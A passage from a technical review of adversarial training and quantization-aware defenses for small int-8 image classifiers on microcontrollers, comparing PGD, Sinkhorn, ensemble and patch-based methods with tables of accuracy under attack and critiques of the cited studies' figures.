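Costa and Pinto set ε to 0.008, about two int-8 steps, and α to 0.0008. They ran ten attack iterations per batch and made 50 passes through the training data. They tried several settings and kept those that did best against PGD. The extra gradient computations slow down training.

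Step 6 matters because each update changes which perturbations are harmful. *rSDNet* (2026) tested fixed training sets made up entirely of attacked images. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, a network trained on PGD images classified at least 97.8% of attacked test images correctly but only 65.2% of clean ones. The gap probably means that the network learned to recognise the perturbations themselves, so its high accuracy on attacked images is little evidence of how it would perform under a new attack.

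### Ensemble and Sinkhorn training

Ensemble adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples made for other networks, which is meant to protect it against transfer attacks. A developer can generate these examples separately from the training, so the method is easier to scale to large datasets than PGD training. Costa and Pinto generated theirs with PGD and FGSM, both with a limit of 0.008.

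Ensemble training replaces the worst perturbation for the current network in the min-max objective with one that raised the loss of a different network. The current network can have a small loss on that perturbation and still have a large loss on its own worst one.

Sinkhorn adversarial training keeps the PGD examples but changes the loss. It compares the network's internal representations of the clean images with those of their attacked versions, and penalises the distance between the two groups. The distance comes from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution of mass onto another. If T(a, b) is the cheapest cost of moving group a onto group b, with a smoothing term that makes it quick to compute, the Sinkhorn divergence is:

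S(a, b) = T(a, b) − ½ T(a, a) − ½ T(b, b)

The last two terms correct for the smoothing, so the divergence is zero when the groups coincide. Minimising the divergence trains the network to represent attacked images much like clean ones.

### Clean accuracy after quantization

Costa and Pinto retrained each full-precision network and then applied the same post-training quantization as before. They held that they could not retrain the integer networks directly because these have no exact gradient, although training with simulated rounding is an alternative. The clean accuracies of the int-8 networks were:

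| Task | Undefended | PGD training | Sinkhorn training | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Person detection | 91.0% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 74.8% |
| Coffee diseases | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 97.4% |

Almost all of the loss in clean accuracy comes from adversarial training. Converting the PGD-trained networks from float-32 to int-8 changed their clean accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

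The drop of 12.5 points for the PGD-trained person detector is probably overstated. Its full-precision version scored 78.9% under AutoAttack, slightly more than its reported clean accuracy of 78.7%. That should be impossible on the same images, because AutoAttack can only turn correct answers into wrong ones. The two figures probably come from different sets of test images.

The L0 distortion gives an estimate of the detector's clean accuracy on the attacked images. AutoAttack changed an average of 2,043 of the 27,648 values in each image. If it left images unchanged when it found no adversarial example, it altered about 7.4% of them. Adding these to the 78.9% that survived the attack gives a clean accuracy of about 86%. The same calculation gives 82.0% for CIFAR-10 and 95.5% for coffee, close to the reported 82.2% and 95.9%, so the method seems sound.

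PGD training lowered the person detector's accuracy on those images by about 5 points, from 91.3% for the undefended version. Huckelberry and colleagues measured 86.5% for an undefended full-precision person detector, which would put the drop at about 8 points. Either figure is much closer to the 5.7 points lost on CIFAR-10.

### Accuracy under attack

Costa and Pinto tested the retrained networks with the attacks that had been most effective against the undefended ones. They crafted the DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack examples on each retrained full-precision network and transferred them to its integer versions. They ran Square, Boundary and GeoDA directly on each version. The table gives the PGD-trained networks' adversarial accuracies (%) in the order float-32 / int-16 / int-8.

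| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Person detection | Coffee diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 69.3 / 70.7 / 73.2 | 78.9 / 81.0 / 81.4 | 70.1 / 70.5 / 76.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 2.0 / 3.5 / 18.0 | 25.4 / 36.4 / 42.6 | 12.5 / 14.0 / 29.5 |
| DeepFool | 11.0 / 37.2 / 43.4 | 14.6 / 41.8 / 43.6 | 4.8 / 16.0 / 25.9 |
| Square (L-infinity) | 66.0 / 72.0 / 79.0 | 81.0 / 85.0 / 88.0 | 88.0 / 93.0 / 95.5 |
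| Square (L2) | 63.5 / 44.5 / 54.0 | 76.0 / 78.5 / 83.5 | 60.0 / 61.0 / 67.0 |
| Boundary | 18.5 / 17.5 / 79.5 | not run | 2.5 / 3.0 / 1.5 |
| GeoDA | 13.0 / 13.0 / 13.0 | not run | 2.0 / 2.0 / 2.0 |

The direct-attack scores in the table are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that Costa and Pinto ran those attacks on only 200 images. Differences of a few points between these scores could easily be due to chance.

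The clearest evidence that PGD training works comes from the full-precision networks, where rounding can't affect the results. The L-infinity version of Square, which uses no gradients, reduced the undefended full-precision CIFAR-10 network to 6.1% accuracy. The PGD-trained network kept 66.0%, even though Square's perturbation limit of 0.015 was almost twice the limit used in training. AutoAttack, which relies mostly on gradients, reduced the same trained network to 69.3% with a smaller limit. If the training had only masked gradients, Square should have reduced accuracy much further.

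Under AutoAttack, the int-8 person detector improved from 2.2% to 81.4% and the int-8 coffee network from 9.5% to 76.9%. The coffee network faced the more demanding test because Costa and Pinto set AutoAttack's limit at 0.009, slightly above the training limit. For CIFAR-10 and person detection, they set it at 0.004, half the training limit.

The low scores under Carlini-Wagner, Boundary and GeoDA do not contradict this, because these attacks search for the smallest change that works, which makes average distortion the better measure. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, PGD training raised the average distortion from 0.26 to 0.66 for Carlini-Wagner, from 0.19 to 0.81 for Boundary, and from 0.77 to 1.29 for GeoDA.

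The next table compares the training methods on the int-8 CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | Sinkhorn training | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 9.8% | 73.2% | 72.3% | 8.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 5.6% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepFool | 78.4% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 77.4% |
| Square (L-infinity) | 82.3% | 79.0% | 73.6% | 66.0% |
| Square (L2) | 67.8% | 54.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% |
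| Boundary | 6.5% | 79.5% | 17.3% | 83.5% |
| GeoDA | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Under AutoAttack and both versions of Square, the PGD-trained int-8 network scored higher than the Sinkhorn-trained one on all three tasks, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher on all three. Sinkhorn training had a slight lead in DeepFool's distortion (0.45 against 0.42 for CIFAR-10, 2.88 against 2.80 for person detection, and 1.84 against 1.73 for coffee). Costa and Pinto rate Sinkhorn training slightly ahead overall, but these results give a developer no reason to prefer it over PGD training, which is simpler.

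### Why DeepFool examples do more harm to the trained network

Under DeepFool, the int-8 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 78.4% without a defense and 43.4% with PGD training. This difference doesn't show that PGD training made the network less robust, because the two scores come from different adversarial examples. DeepFool needed an average L2 distortion of 0.08 on the undefended network and 0.42 on the PGD-trained one.

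A distortion of 0.08 changes each input value by about 0.4 int-8 steps on average, which rounding mostly erases, while a distortion of 0.42 changes each value by about 1.9 steps and mostly survives rounding. Costa and Pinto give the same explanation.

The int-16 results support it. Rounding the input to int-16 barely affects either set of examples, so the gain from int-16 to int-8 roughly indicates how much the coarser rounding helps.

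| Task and network | Average change in int-8 steps | int-16 | int-8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.4 | 46.1% | 78.4% | 32.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 1.9 | 37.2% | 43.4% | 6.2 points |
| Person detection, undefended | 0.3 | 49.9% | 69.9% | 20.0 points |
| Person detection, PGD-trained | 4.3 | 41.8% | 43.6% | 1.8 points |
| Coffee, undefended | 0.5 | 8.0% | 40.6% | 32.6 points |
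| Coffee, PGD-trained | 1.1 | 16.0% | 25.9% | 9.9 points |

Int-8 rounding added 20 to 33 points of accuracy when the perturbation DeepFool needed was smaller than one quantization step, but fewer than 10 points when it was larger, with the smallest gain at the largest perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker must make changes about five times as large to fool the adversarially trained network as to fool the one without adversarial training, and rounding doesn't block changes of that size. Changes of a full quantization step or more get past the rounding on both networks, but the adversarially trained network is much harder to fool with them. Its AutoAttack score is 73.2%, compared with 9.8% for the other network.

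### Why ensemble training gave almost nothing

With ensemble training, the int-8 CIFAR-10 network had 8.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the undefended network's 9.8%. The int-8 person detector scored 2.3% and the coffee network 10.4%, both within a point of their undefended versions. DeepFool's distortion stayed at 0.08 for CIFAR-10, fell from 0.22 to 0.06 for person detection and rose from 0.80 to 0.85 for coffee. The person detector gained no visible benefit and lost a lot of clean accuracy, ending with the lowest of any of the adversarially trained versions.

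Ensemble training may have failed because its training examples came from other networks and were therefore not the worst ones for the network being trained. This is more likely than either explanation from Costa and Pinto. They believe that generating the examples with stronger attacks would improve the method, but they already used PGD alongside FGSM, with the same settings as in PGD training. They add that ensemble training does not address rounding or the differences between the gradients of the full-precision and integer networks. That does not explain the failure, because the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, which has no rounding, scored only 5.3%.

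The test also did not match the purpose of ensemble training, which is to prepare a network for adversarial examples crafted on unrelated networks, such as the surrogate that Huckelberry and colleagues trained on a device's outputs. Costa and Pinto crafted the AutoAttack examples on the full-precision version of the network they were attacking. Ensemble training might give some protection against examples from a surrogate, but a developer who has published the full-precision network could not rely on it.

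Costa and Pinto conclude that none of the training-based defenses mitigates the transfer of adversarial examples, meaning that examples crafted on a defended full-precision network still work nearly as well on its integer versions. Among AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner examples, the largest loss of effectiveness was 17.2 points, for Carlini-Wagner on the PGD-trained person detector. But PGD training leaves far fewer effective examples to transfer, so it does protect the int-8 network against transfer attacks.

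### Does robustness survive the conversion to integers?

Costa and Pinto report that whenever a defense works on a full-precision network, it also works on the int-16 and int-8 versions, but a defense that works on the quantized versions does not always work on the full-precision network. They count a defense as successful if the network's accuracy under attack is less than 20 points below the undefended network's clean accuracy. The resulting thresholds are 67.5% for CIFAR-10, 71% for person detection and 77% for coffee.

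By these thresholds, adversarial training succeeded on a full-precision network in nine combinations of method, task and attack: five with PGD training, four with Sinkhorn training and none with ensemble training. It also succeeded on the int-8 network in all nine cases and on the int-16 network in eight.

The exception is the Sinkhorn-trained coffee network under GeoDA, with an accuracy of 93.6% in float-32, 6.4% in int-16 and 86.8% in int-8. These figures are too doubtful to count for or against the rule, though they would refute it for int-16 if correct. GeoDA reduced every version of the PGD-trained coffee network to 2.0%, which makes the float-32 and int-8 figures for the Sinkhorn-trained network look out of place. The float-32 and int-16 figures also add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the attack's success rate, entered by mistake as an accuracy.

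The scores for the L2 version of Square on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network are not comparable, because the attack evidently exceeded its own distortion limit on the integer versions. Costa and Pinto limited the L2 distortion to 1, but it averaged 7.87 on the int-16 network and 2.23 on the int-8 network. These distortions explain why the score fell from 63.5% in float-32 to 44.5% in int-16 and 54.0% in int-8, which could otherwise look like robustness lost in the conversion. The float-32 score is also below the threshold, so the case does not formally break the rule.

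The rule should hold for int-8 because rounding moves each input value by at most about 0.002. If the full-precision network classifies an image correctly after any change of up to 0.008, it should also withstand an attack of up to 0.006 followed by rounding of the input. This argument does not cover rounding of the weights and activations, but the conversion reduces clean accuracy only slightly, which suggests that this rounding does little harm.

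The rule may fail at lower precision. Costa and Pinto cite Song and colleagues, who rounded only the weights and found that below 5 bits, adversarially trained networks became more vulnerable than their full-precision equivalents.

The tests on int-8 networks were also fairly easy to pass. AutoAttack's examples were generated on the full-precision network, and Square works badly on coarse outputs even without a defense. An attack using approximate gradients of the trained int-8 network would test the rule much better.

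High int-8 accuracy under attack does not prove that a network is robust, because the attack may have failed. The Boundary attack left the ensemble-trained int-8 CIFAR-10 network at 83.5%, close to its clean accuracy of 85.6%, while the full-precision version fell to 8.5%. AutoAttack broke both versions, so the int-8 network is not robust. The PGD-trained int-8 network's 79.5% under Boundary may also reflect a failed attack, especially as the Sinkhorn-trained network fell to 17.3%.

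### The capacity problem of small networks

Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Capacity is the ability to represent complicated functions, and it grows with the number of layers and channels.

To classify clean images, the decision boundary only has to pass between the training images of different classes. Under the min-max objective, each image becomes the centre of a box that extends by ε in each dimension, and the boundary has to avoid the whole box. The boundary must therefore bend more often and more sharply, which a small network may be unable to do for all images. If it cannot, training lowers the worst-case loss partly by misclassifying some clean images that the network could otherwise have classified correctly.

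The most robust networks are therefore very large. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the top-ranked model for CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255, is a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under attack. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

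The numbers in the network's name stand for 94 layers, each 16 times as wide as in a basic residual network. One layer in its widest part has 3 × 3 × 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about 9.4 million. Even in int-8, that layer would not fit in the few megabytes of flash on a large microcontroller. Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 network has eight layers.

Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy each defended network lost compared with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture. The CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 8/255 lost 7.6 percentage points on average, and individual losses ranged from 0.1 to 15.8. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the average loss was 17.5 points.

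Costa and Pinto's int-8 CIFAR-10 network lost 5.7 points when trained with a limit of 0.008, about a quarter of 8/255. That is three quarters of the average loss, even though the network was trained to resist much smaller changes. This fits the capacity argument but doesn't prove it, because the training methods also differ. For example, about a quarter of the RobustBench networks in that category used additional training data.

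Recent evidence on small networks is scarce. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tested a three-layer network with a 64-number internal representation. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was well below the 84.9% of a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The paper attributes the gap to its network's small size. But that network was trained to limit how strongly its output reacts to any change in the input, without using PGD examples, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and training method.

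Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) found that training with a well-chosen perturbation limit improved performance on clean recordings for both architectures it tested. One of these was ConvNeXt, which was designed for much larger hardware, so the result may not carry over to microcontrollers.

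The difficulty of the task matters as well as the size of the network. PGD training lowered the small coffee network's clean accuracy by only 1.0 point, from 97.0%, on a task with four classes. A network with an easy task probably has capacity left over for robustness. For harder tasks, a developer with unused flash and working memory could try a somewhat larger network before accepting the loss of accuracy, although Costa and Pinto did not test this by varying the size of their networks.

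## Training with the quantization in the loop

Converting an adversarially trained float-32 network to int-8 reduces its robustness very little, but converting it to 3-bit weights can ruin it. Training that simulates the rounding can prevent some of this damage. However, TensorFlow Lite Micro supports only 8-bit and 16-bit activations, so most of the networks that benefit would need other software. Costa and Pinto ran their experiments on microcontroller boards, but the five main studies of other training methods below report no tests on such a chip.

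### Why coarse rounding damages adversarially trained networks

Half a quantization step, the most that rounding can move a weight, is about 0.2% of the weights' range with 8 bits and about 7% with 3 bits. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, separated the effect of this error from the effect of an attack. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by weights W. If rounding changes the weights by ΔW and an attack changes the input by Δx, the layer's output changes by:

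W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx

The first term comes from the attack and the second from the rounding. Song and colleagues ignore the third because it is much smaller. Adversarial training reduces the harm from the first term but does not limit the second, which affects clean images too.

They tested networks with 3-bit weights and floating-point activations on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Besides ordinary and PGD adversarial training, they tried feedback learning, their earlier method. It estimates where a trained network's decision boundaries lie and adds training examples that push those boundaries away from the data.

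| Task and training | Clean, float-32 | Clean, 3-bit | PGD, float-32 | PGD, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.4% | 42.7% | 97.8% | 33.8% |
| MNIST, feedback | 99.2% | 99.0% | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 47.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 19.8% | 66.8% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-10, feedback | 93.8% | 90.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

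Costa and Pinto cite this work for the loss of robustness below 5 bits. At 3 bits, however, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network mainly lost its ability to classify images at all. It classified only 19.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack lowered that to 17.9%.

Song and colleagues explain the loss with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the matrix ΔW, it is the largest error that rounding can cause in the layer's output for an input of length 1. In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, this constant was above 2 after adversarial training and lower after the other two kinds of training.

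The explanation does not fit the other layers they measured, where the feedback-trained network had the highest constants yet was damaged least by rounding. The ordinary network had lower constants in those layers and still lost 47 points of clean accuracy. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) nevertheless adopted the same constant as a measure of quantization damage, because it can be computed from the weights alone, without test images.

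These attacks did take the rounding into account. When only the weights are integers, the output still changes smoothly with the input, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient.

Song and colleagues also passed the weights of the last few layers through a logarithmic curve, with the stated aim of masking gradients. On the 3-bit feedback-trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5.9% to 86.9%. Accuracy on weak FGSM examples transferred from another network barely changed, from 60.3% to 59.7%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack still reduced accuracy to 23.1%. The curve made adversarial examples harder for some attacks to find but did not remove them. The curve accounts for the whole average gain of 27.84 points that the paper reports over feedback learning alone.

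### The straight-through estimator on one weight

The straight-through estimator treats the derivative of rounding as 1, which lets a developer train a network whose weights are rounded in every forward pass.

Suppose a network has a single weight w with a quantization step of 0.25. The input is always 2, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Training starts at w = 0.30 with a learning rate of 0.02.

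1. Dividing 0.30 by the step gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the network uses a weight of 0.25. The output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25.
2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rounded weight is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −2.
3. A tiny change to 0.30 doesn't change the rounded weight, so the true derivative of the rounding is 0. The gradient for w would be −2 × 0 = 0, and w would never move. The estimator replaces the 0 with 1, which gives a gradient of −2.
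4. The update raises w by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, to 0.34. This still rounds to 0.25, so the output stays the same.
5. The next update raises w to 0.38. Dividing by the step now gives 1.52, which rounds to 2. The network uses a weight of 0.50, the output is 1 and the loss is 0.

The finished network stores the integer 2 and discards the 0.38. The floating-point copy is essential during training because without it the first update, which was too small to change the integer, would have been lost.

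Lin and colleagues write the estimator as x + stop_gradient(Quantize(x) − x). In the forward pass, the two x terms cancel and leave the rounded value. In the backward pass, the software treats the stop_gradient term as a constant, so the derivative is 1. The same expression works for activations, and an attacker can use it to carry a gradient back to the image.

### Retraining a network for TensorFlow Lite Micro

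Costa and Pinto held that they could not retrain their integer networks directly. They also consider the straight-through estimator unavailable under TensorFlow Lite Micro's rules, because the split between integer and fractional bits varies between arrays, even within a layer. They argue that the only way to get a gradient is therefore to convert everything back to floating point.

Quantization-aware training works on a floating-point network, so a developer doesn't need to train the finished int-8 file. The training makes the rounding error part of the loss (TensorFlow, 2020). TensorFlow's guide describes the result as a model that other tools use to produce the quantized one. In TensorFlow's *Quantization aware training in Keras example*, the weights are still float-32 after this training and are converted to integers later.

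ML Platform's *quantization aware training*, Arm's sample script for embedded Arm hardware, takes the same approach. It computes the backward pass in full floating point and actually rounds values only when it generates the TensorFlow Lite file.

The simulation can handle varying scales by giving each array its own. Jacob and colleagues designed this kind of training for the same integer format. A developer could therefore run the PGD training loop on the simulated network and then convert the trained network. The simulation may not match the chip's integer arithmetic bit for bit, but training doesn't require it to.

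Training with the quantization in the loop might not have helped Costa and Pinto much, because converting their PGD-trained networks to int-8 had barely changed the clean accuracy.

### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct comparison at int-8 in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. They compressed networks first, then trained them on PGD examples for three passes through the data, compared with 20 for full adversarial training. The table shows their results for ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

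| Network | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, float-32 | 85.7% | 57.2% |
| Adversarially trained, converted to int-8 | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| The same int-8 network after ordinary fine-tuning | 90.8% | 4.0% |
| The same int-8 network after adversarial fine-tuning | 84.3% | 57.2% |
| Ordinary, converted to int-8 | 88.2% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary int-8 network after adversarial fine-tuning | 84.2% | 60.0% |

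Simply converting the adversarially trained network to int-8 caused no measurable loss in accuracy. Quantization-aware training followed by adversarial fine-tuning was slightly less accurate, at 83.2% on clean images and 55.4% under PGD. It also did not make an eight-layer network more robust on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

Fine-tuning a quantized network on clean images is a common way to recover lost accuracy, but here it destroyed nearly all the robustness, as the third row of the table shows. Developers who add quantization-aware training after adversarial training therefore have to keep using adversarial examples during that step.

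Below 8 bits, the results depended on the network. At int-4, ResNet-18 kept more of its clean accuracy and robustness with quantization-aware training. The eight-layer network, which is closer to what fits on a microcontroller, did not work at all at int-4 with the same method.

Fine-tuning is also much faster. On CIFAR-10, using one graphics card, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, adversarial fine-tuning took about 14, and adversarial fine-tuning of a compressed network took about 10.

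The absolute robustness figures may be unreliable. The adversarially trained eight-layer network kept 82.5% accuracy under PGD on Fashion-MNIST, while a much larger adversarially trained network kept only 9.4% under AutoAttack on the same task. Either the PGD test was too easy or the larger network was badly trained. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the main results list a clean accuracy of 86.5% before compression, but the complete results in the appendix list 68.6%.

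Comparisons within each set of results are more useful. In the main results for the large CIFAR-10 network, the fine-tuned int-8 version kept 20.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 20.0% for the fully trained float-32 version. Thorsteinsson and colleagues used software that simulates integer arithmetic during training, so their attacks on the quantized networks presumably used approximate gradients that account for the rounding.

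### Keeping perturbations from growing between layers

Lin and colleagues proposed Defensive Quantization, which trains the network so that perturbations cannot grow from layer to layer.

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If each of eight layers can multiply a difference by up to 1.5, the network can multiply it by up to 1.5⁸, or about 26. If no layer has a constant above 1, a small difference at the input stays small in every layer, and rounding may erase it.

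For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, the most by which W can lengthen a vector. Computing it at every training step would be too slow, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = classification loss + (β/2) × sum over layers of ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W leaves the length of every vector unchanged. For convolutional layers, they first rearrange the weights into a matrix. In residual networks, where a layer's input is added to its output, they replace the sum with a weighted average so that the addition doesn't increase the constant.

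They tested a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with activations of 1 to 5 bits. Adding the penalty with β = 0.001 raised the 5-bit version's accuracy from 94.7% to 95.8% on clean images and from 30.2% to 51.8% under FGSM at 8/255. The 1-bit version improved from 42.0% to 95.8% on clean images and from 9.0% to 51.3% under FGSM. Most of the gain over the ordinary full-precision network comes from the penalty, which raised that network's accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding the activations added at most another 2.7 points.

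FGSM is a weak test, though, and the results are different under PGD. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at 8/255, first without and then with Defensive Quantization at 1 bit. The transferred examples came from a separately trained network.

| Training | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% to 4% | 64% to 50% |
| FGSM from a random starting point | 43% to 50% | 91% to 92% |
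| PGD | 44% to 50% | 83% to 86% |

On its own, the method offers almost no protection against PGD. Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks, but it made the ordinarily trained network's result 14 points worse. Combined with adversarial training, it added 6 or 7 points under direct attack. The direct attacks used the straight-through estimator to account for the rounding.

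An experiment in their appendix tests more directly whether training can adapt to rounding. They ran PGD training on a ResNet-18, simulating 2-bit activations throughout. Its clean accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 83.5% at full precision, and its accuracy under direct PGD was 48.9%, compared with 50.5%. The gap was larger on transferred examples, at 59.4% compared with 65.6%. So a network with very coarse activations can learn most of the robustness of a full-precision one if the rounding is simulated during training.

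Song and colleagues, by contrast, report that adding quantization-aware training to adversarial training made their networks worse, and they argue that the two have conflicting goals. They give no figures for this result. They also rounded weights, whereas Lin and colleagues rounded activations. When Song and colleagues tried to reproduce Defensive Quantization, they got weaker results than Lin and colleagues had reported. They also say that its penalty takes a lot of computation in deep, wide networks.

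### A ternary network and Jacobian regularization

Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*, designed a network for the STM32H7 microcontroller. Its weights are ternary, meaning each takes one of three values. During training, the researchers rounded only some of the weights at first, favoring those that rounding changes least, and increased the share until all were ternary. They used QKeras, a Google library for quantization-aware training. The network shrank from 4,496 KB to 410 KB of flash, a size they calculated without running it on the chip.

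They attribute the network's robustness to Jacobian regularization. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by about J·δ, whose length is at most ‖J‖ × ‖δ‖, where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Jacobian regularization trains the network to keep this number small:

loss = classification loss + λ × ‖J‖²

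A Lipschitz constant limits how far a network can stretch any difference at all, while this penalty only acts around the training inputs.

Ayaz and colleagues did not add the penalty; their training settings list plain cross-entropy as the loss. Instead, they argue in a theorem that QKeras applies Jacobian regularization automatically, because backpropagation computes the Jacobian of each layer. This argument fails because using a derivative to update the weights does not make the derivative smaller. All training by backpropagation uses these derivatives, including the training of their full-precision network, which they describe as having no such protection.

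Their main result is that accuracy under attack averaged 8.3 points higher than an MLPerf Tiny benchmark network's on CIFAR-10, and 79.5 points higher on a subset of Google's Speech Commands recordings. The individual scores raise doubts about the attacks.

| Task and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Square | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, benchmark | 85.0% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 65.5% | 82.9% |
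| CIFAR-10, ternary | 80.6% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% | 83.8% |
| Speech, benchmark | 89.1% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
| Speech, ternary | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

The ternary CIFAR-10 network scored higher under three of the four attacks than on clean images. The small sample of 100 attacked CIFAR-10 images may explain part of this. The FGSM and PGD attacks were also extremely weak. Their L1 limit of 0.6 allows an average change of about 0.15 brightness levels per pixel in a 1,024-pixel grey-scale image.

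The Square attack had the opposite setting, an L-infinity limit of 0.6, which is more than half the full brightness range. A working attack with a limit that large should bring either network's accuracy close to zero. On the speech task, four very different attacks left the benchmark network within 0.7 points of the same score. This suggests a shared fault, perhaps in how the altered recordings reached the network.

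Ayaz and colleagues ran a second set of tests on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with PGD limits of up to 32/255. The ternary network beat an earlier hybrid quantization method under FGSM and PGD. Under Square, it did slightly worse than a defense based on random noise. The gradients for these attacks probably came from QKeras's approximation of the rounding, which the paper doesn't discuss. The researchers also didn't test transferred examples to rule out gradient masking.

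### Patches that work at every bit-width

All the attacks so far either change the whole image a little or search for the smallest change. An adversarial patch instead replaces a small area with any pattern the attacker chooses, as a printed sticker would. These changes are far larger than a quantization step, so rounding the input cannot erase them.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that patches keep a success rate above 70% even on 2-bit networks. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) found more mixed results. They made 6×6-pixel patches on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to versions that had gone through quantization-aware training. On ResNet-20, a small residual network, one type of patch succeeded on 87.2% of images at 32 bits, 83.7% at 8 bits and 74.2% at 2 bits. Another type's success rate fell from 84.7% at 32 bits to 59.6%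 at 8 bits and 50.3% at 2 bits.

They also found that this transfer occurred even though the gradients pointed in different directions. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the full-precision and 4-bit networks was only 0.06. But when they treated the gradients as images and compared the directions of the edges, the similarity was 0.81. They attribute the transfer to the patch exploiting this shared structure.

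Both papers propose training methods that try to make the versions of a network differ from each other. The 2025 method changes the bit-width during training, generates patches with the quantization in mind and penalises consistent gradients. TriQDef works as follows:

1. One set of weights serves 32-bit, 8-bit, 5-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions of the network, with simulated rounding and the straight-through estimator. Training starts with the higher precisions and adds the lower ones gradually.
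2. Half of each batch carries patches, with the correct labels.
3. One penalty discourages the versions from producing similar edges and textures in their inner layers. A second penalty does the same for their gradients.

The device runs only one version, so the defense adds no computation there. The table compares the success rates of the first patch type on CIFAR-10 under this defense and under ordinary adversarial training on patches. "New" patches have sizes, positions or bit-widths that did not occur in training.

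| Defense | 32-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch training, familiar patches | 51.4% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| TriQDef, familiar patches | 32.4% | 30.2% | 28.4% | 26.2% |
| Patch training, new patches | 77.2% | 73.7% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| TriQDef, new patches | 35.6% | 33.3% | 29.1% | 27.3% |

The advantage on new patches is large, and clean accuracy at 5 bits was only 1.8 points lower than with ordinary quantization-aware training. Removing the inner-layer penalty raised the attack success rate on the 2-bit network from 26.2% to 55.9%, and removing the gradient penalty raised it to 37.6%.

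The main results do not include int-8, which is an obvious gap for microcontrollers. The experiments ran on data-centre graphics cards with simulated rounding. The ImageNet results also probably contain a mistake, because the same two figures for patch training, 53.4% and 37.1%, appear once as attack success rates and once as accuracies under attack.

Most of these tests measure how well attacks transfer from a full-precision network. An attacker who has the int-8 file doesn't need an attack that transfers between bit-widths, and could optimise a patch against that version by simulating its rounding. Guesmi and colleagues generate patches this way in a variant of their own training.

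## Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the only training-based defense in Costa and Pinto's study that uses no adversarial examples. A developer trains the same architecture twice, the second time on the first network's probabilities instead of the correct labels. The resulting int-8 CIFAR-10 network had 80.0% accuracy under one attack and 3.0% under another. High scores such as the 80.0% mostly reflect gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the attack cannot find them.

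### Training on a teacher's probabilities

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities F:

F_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but does not change their order.

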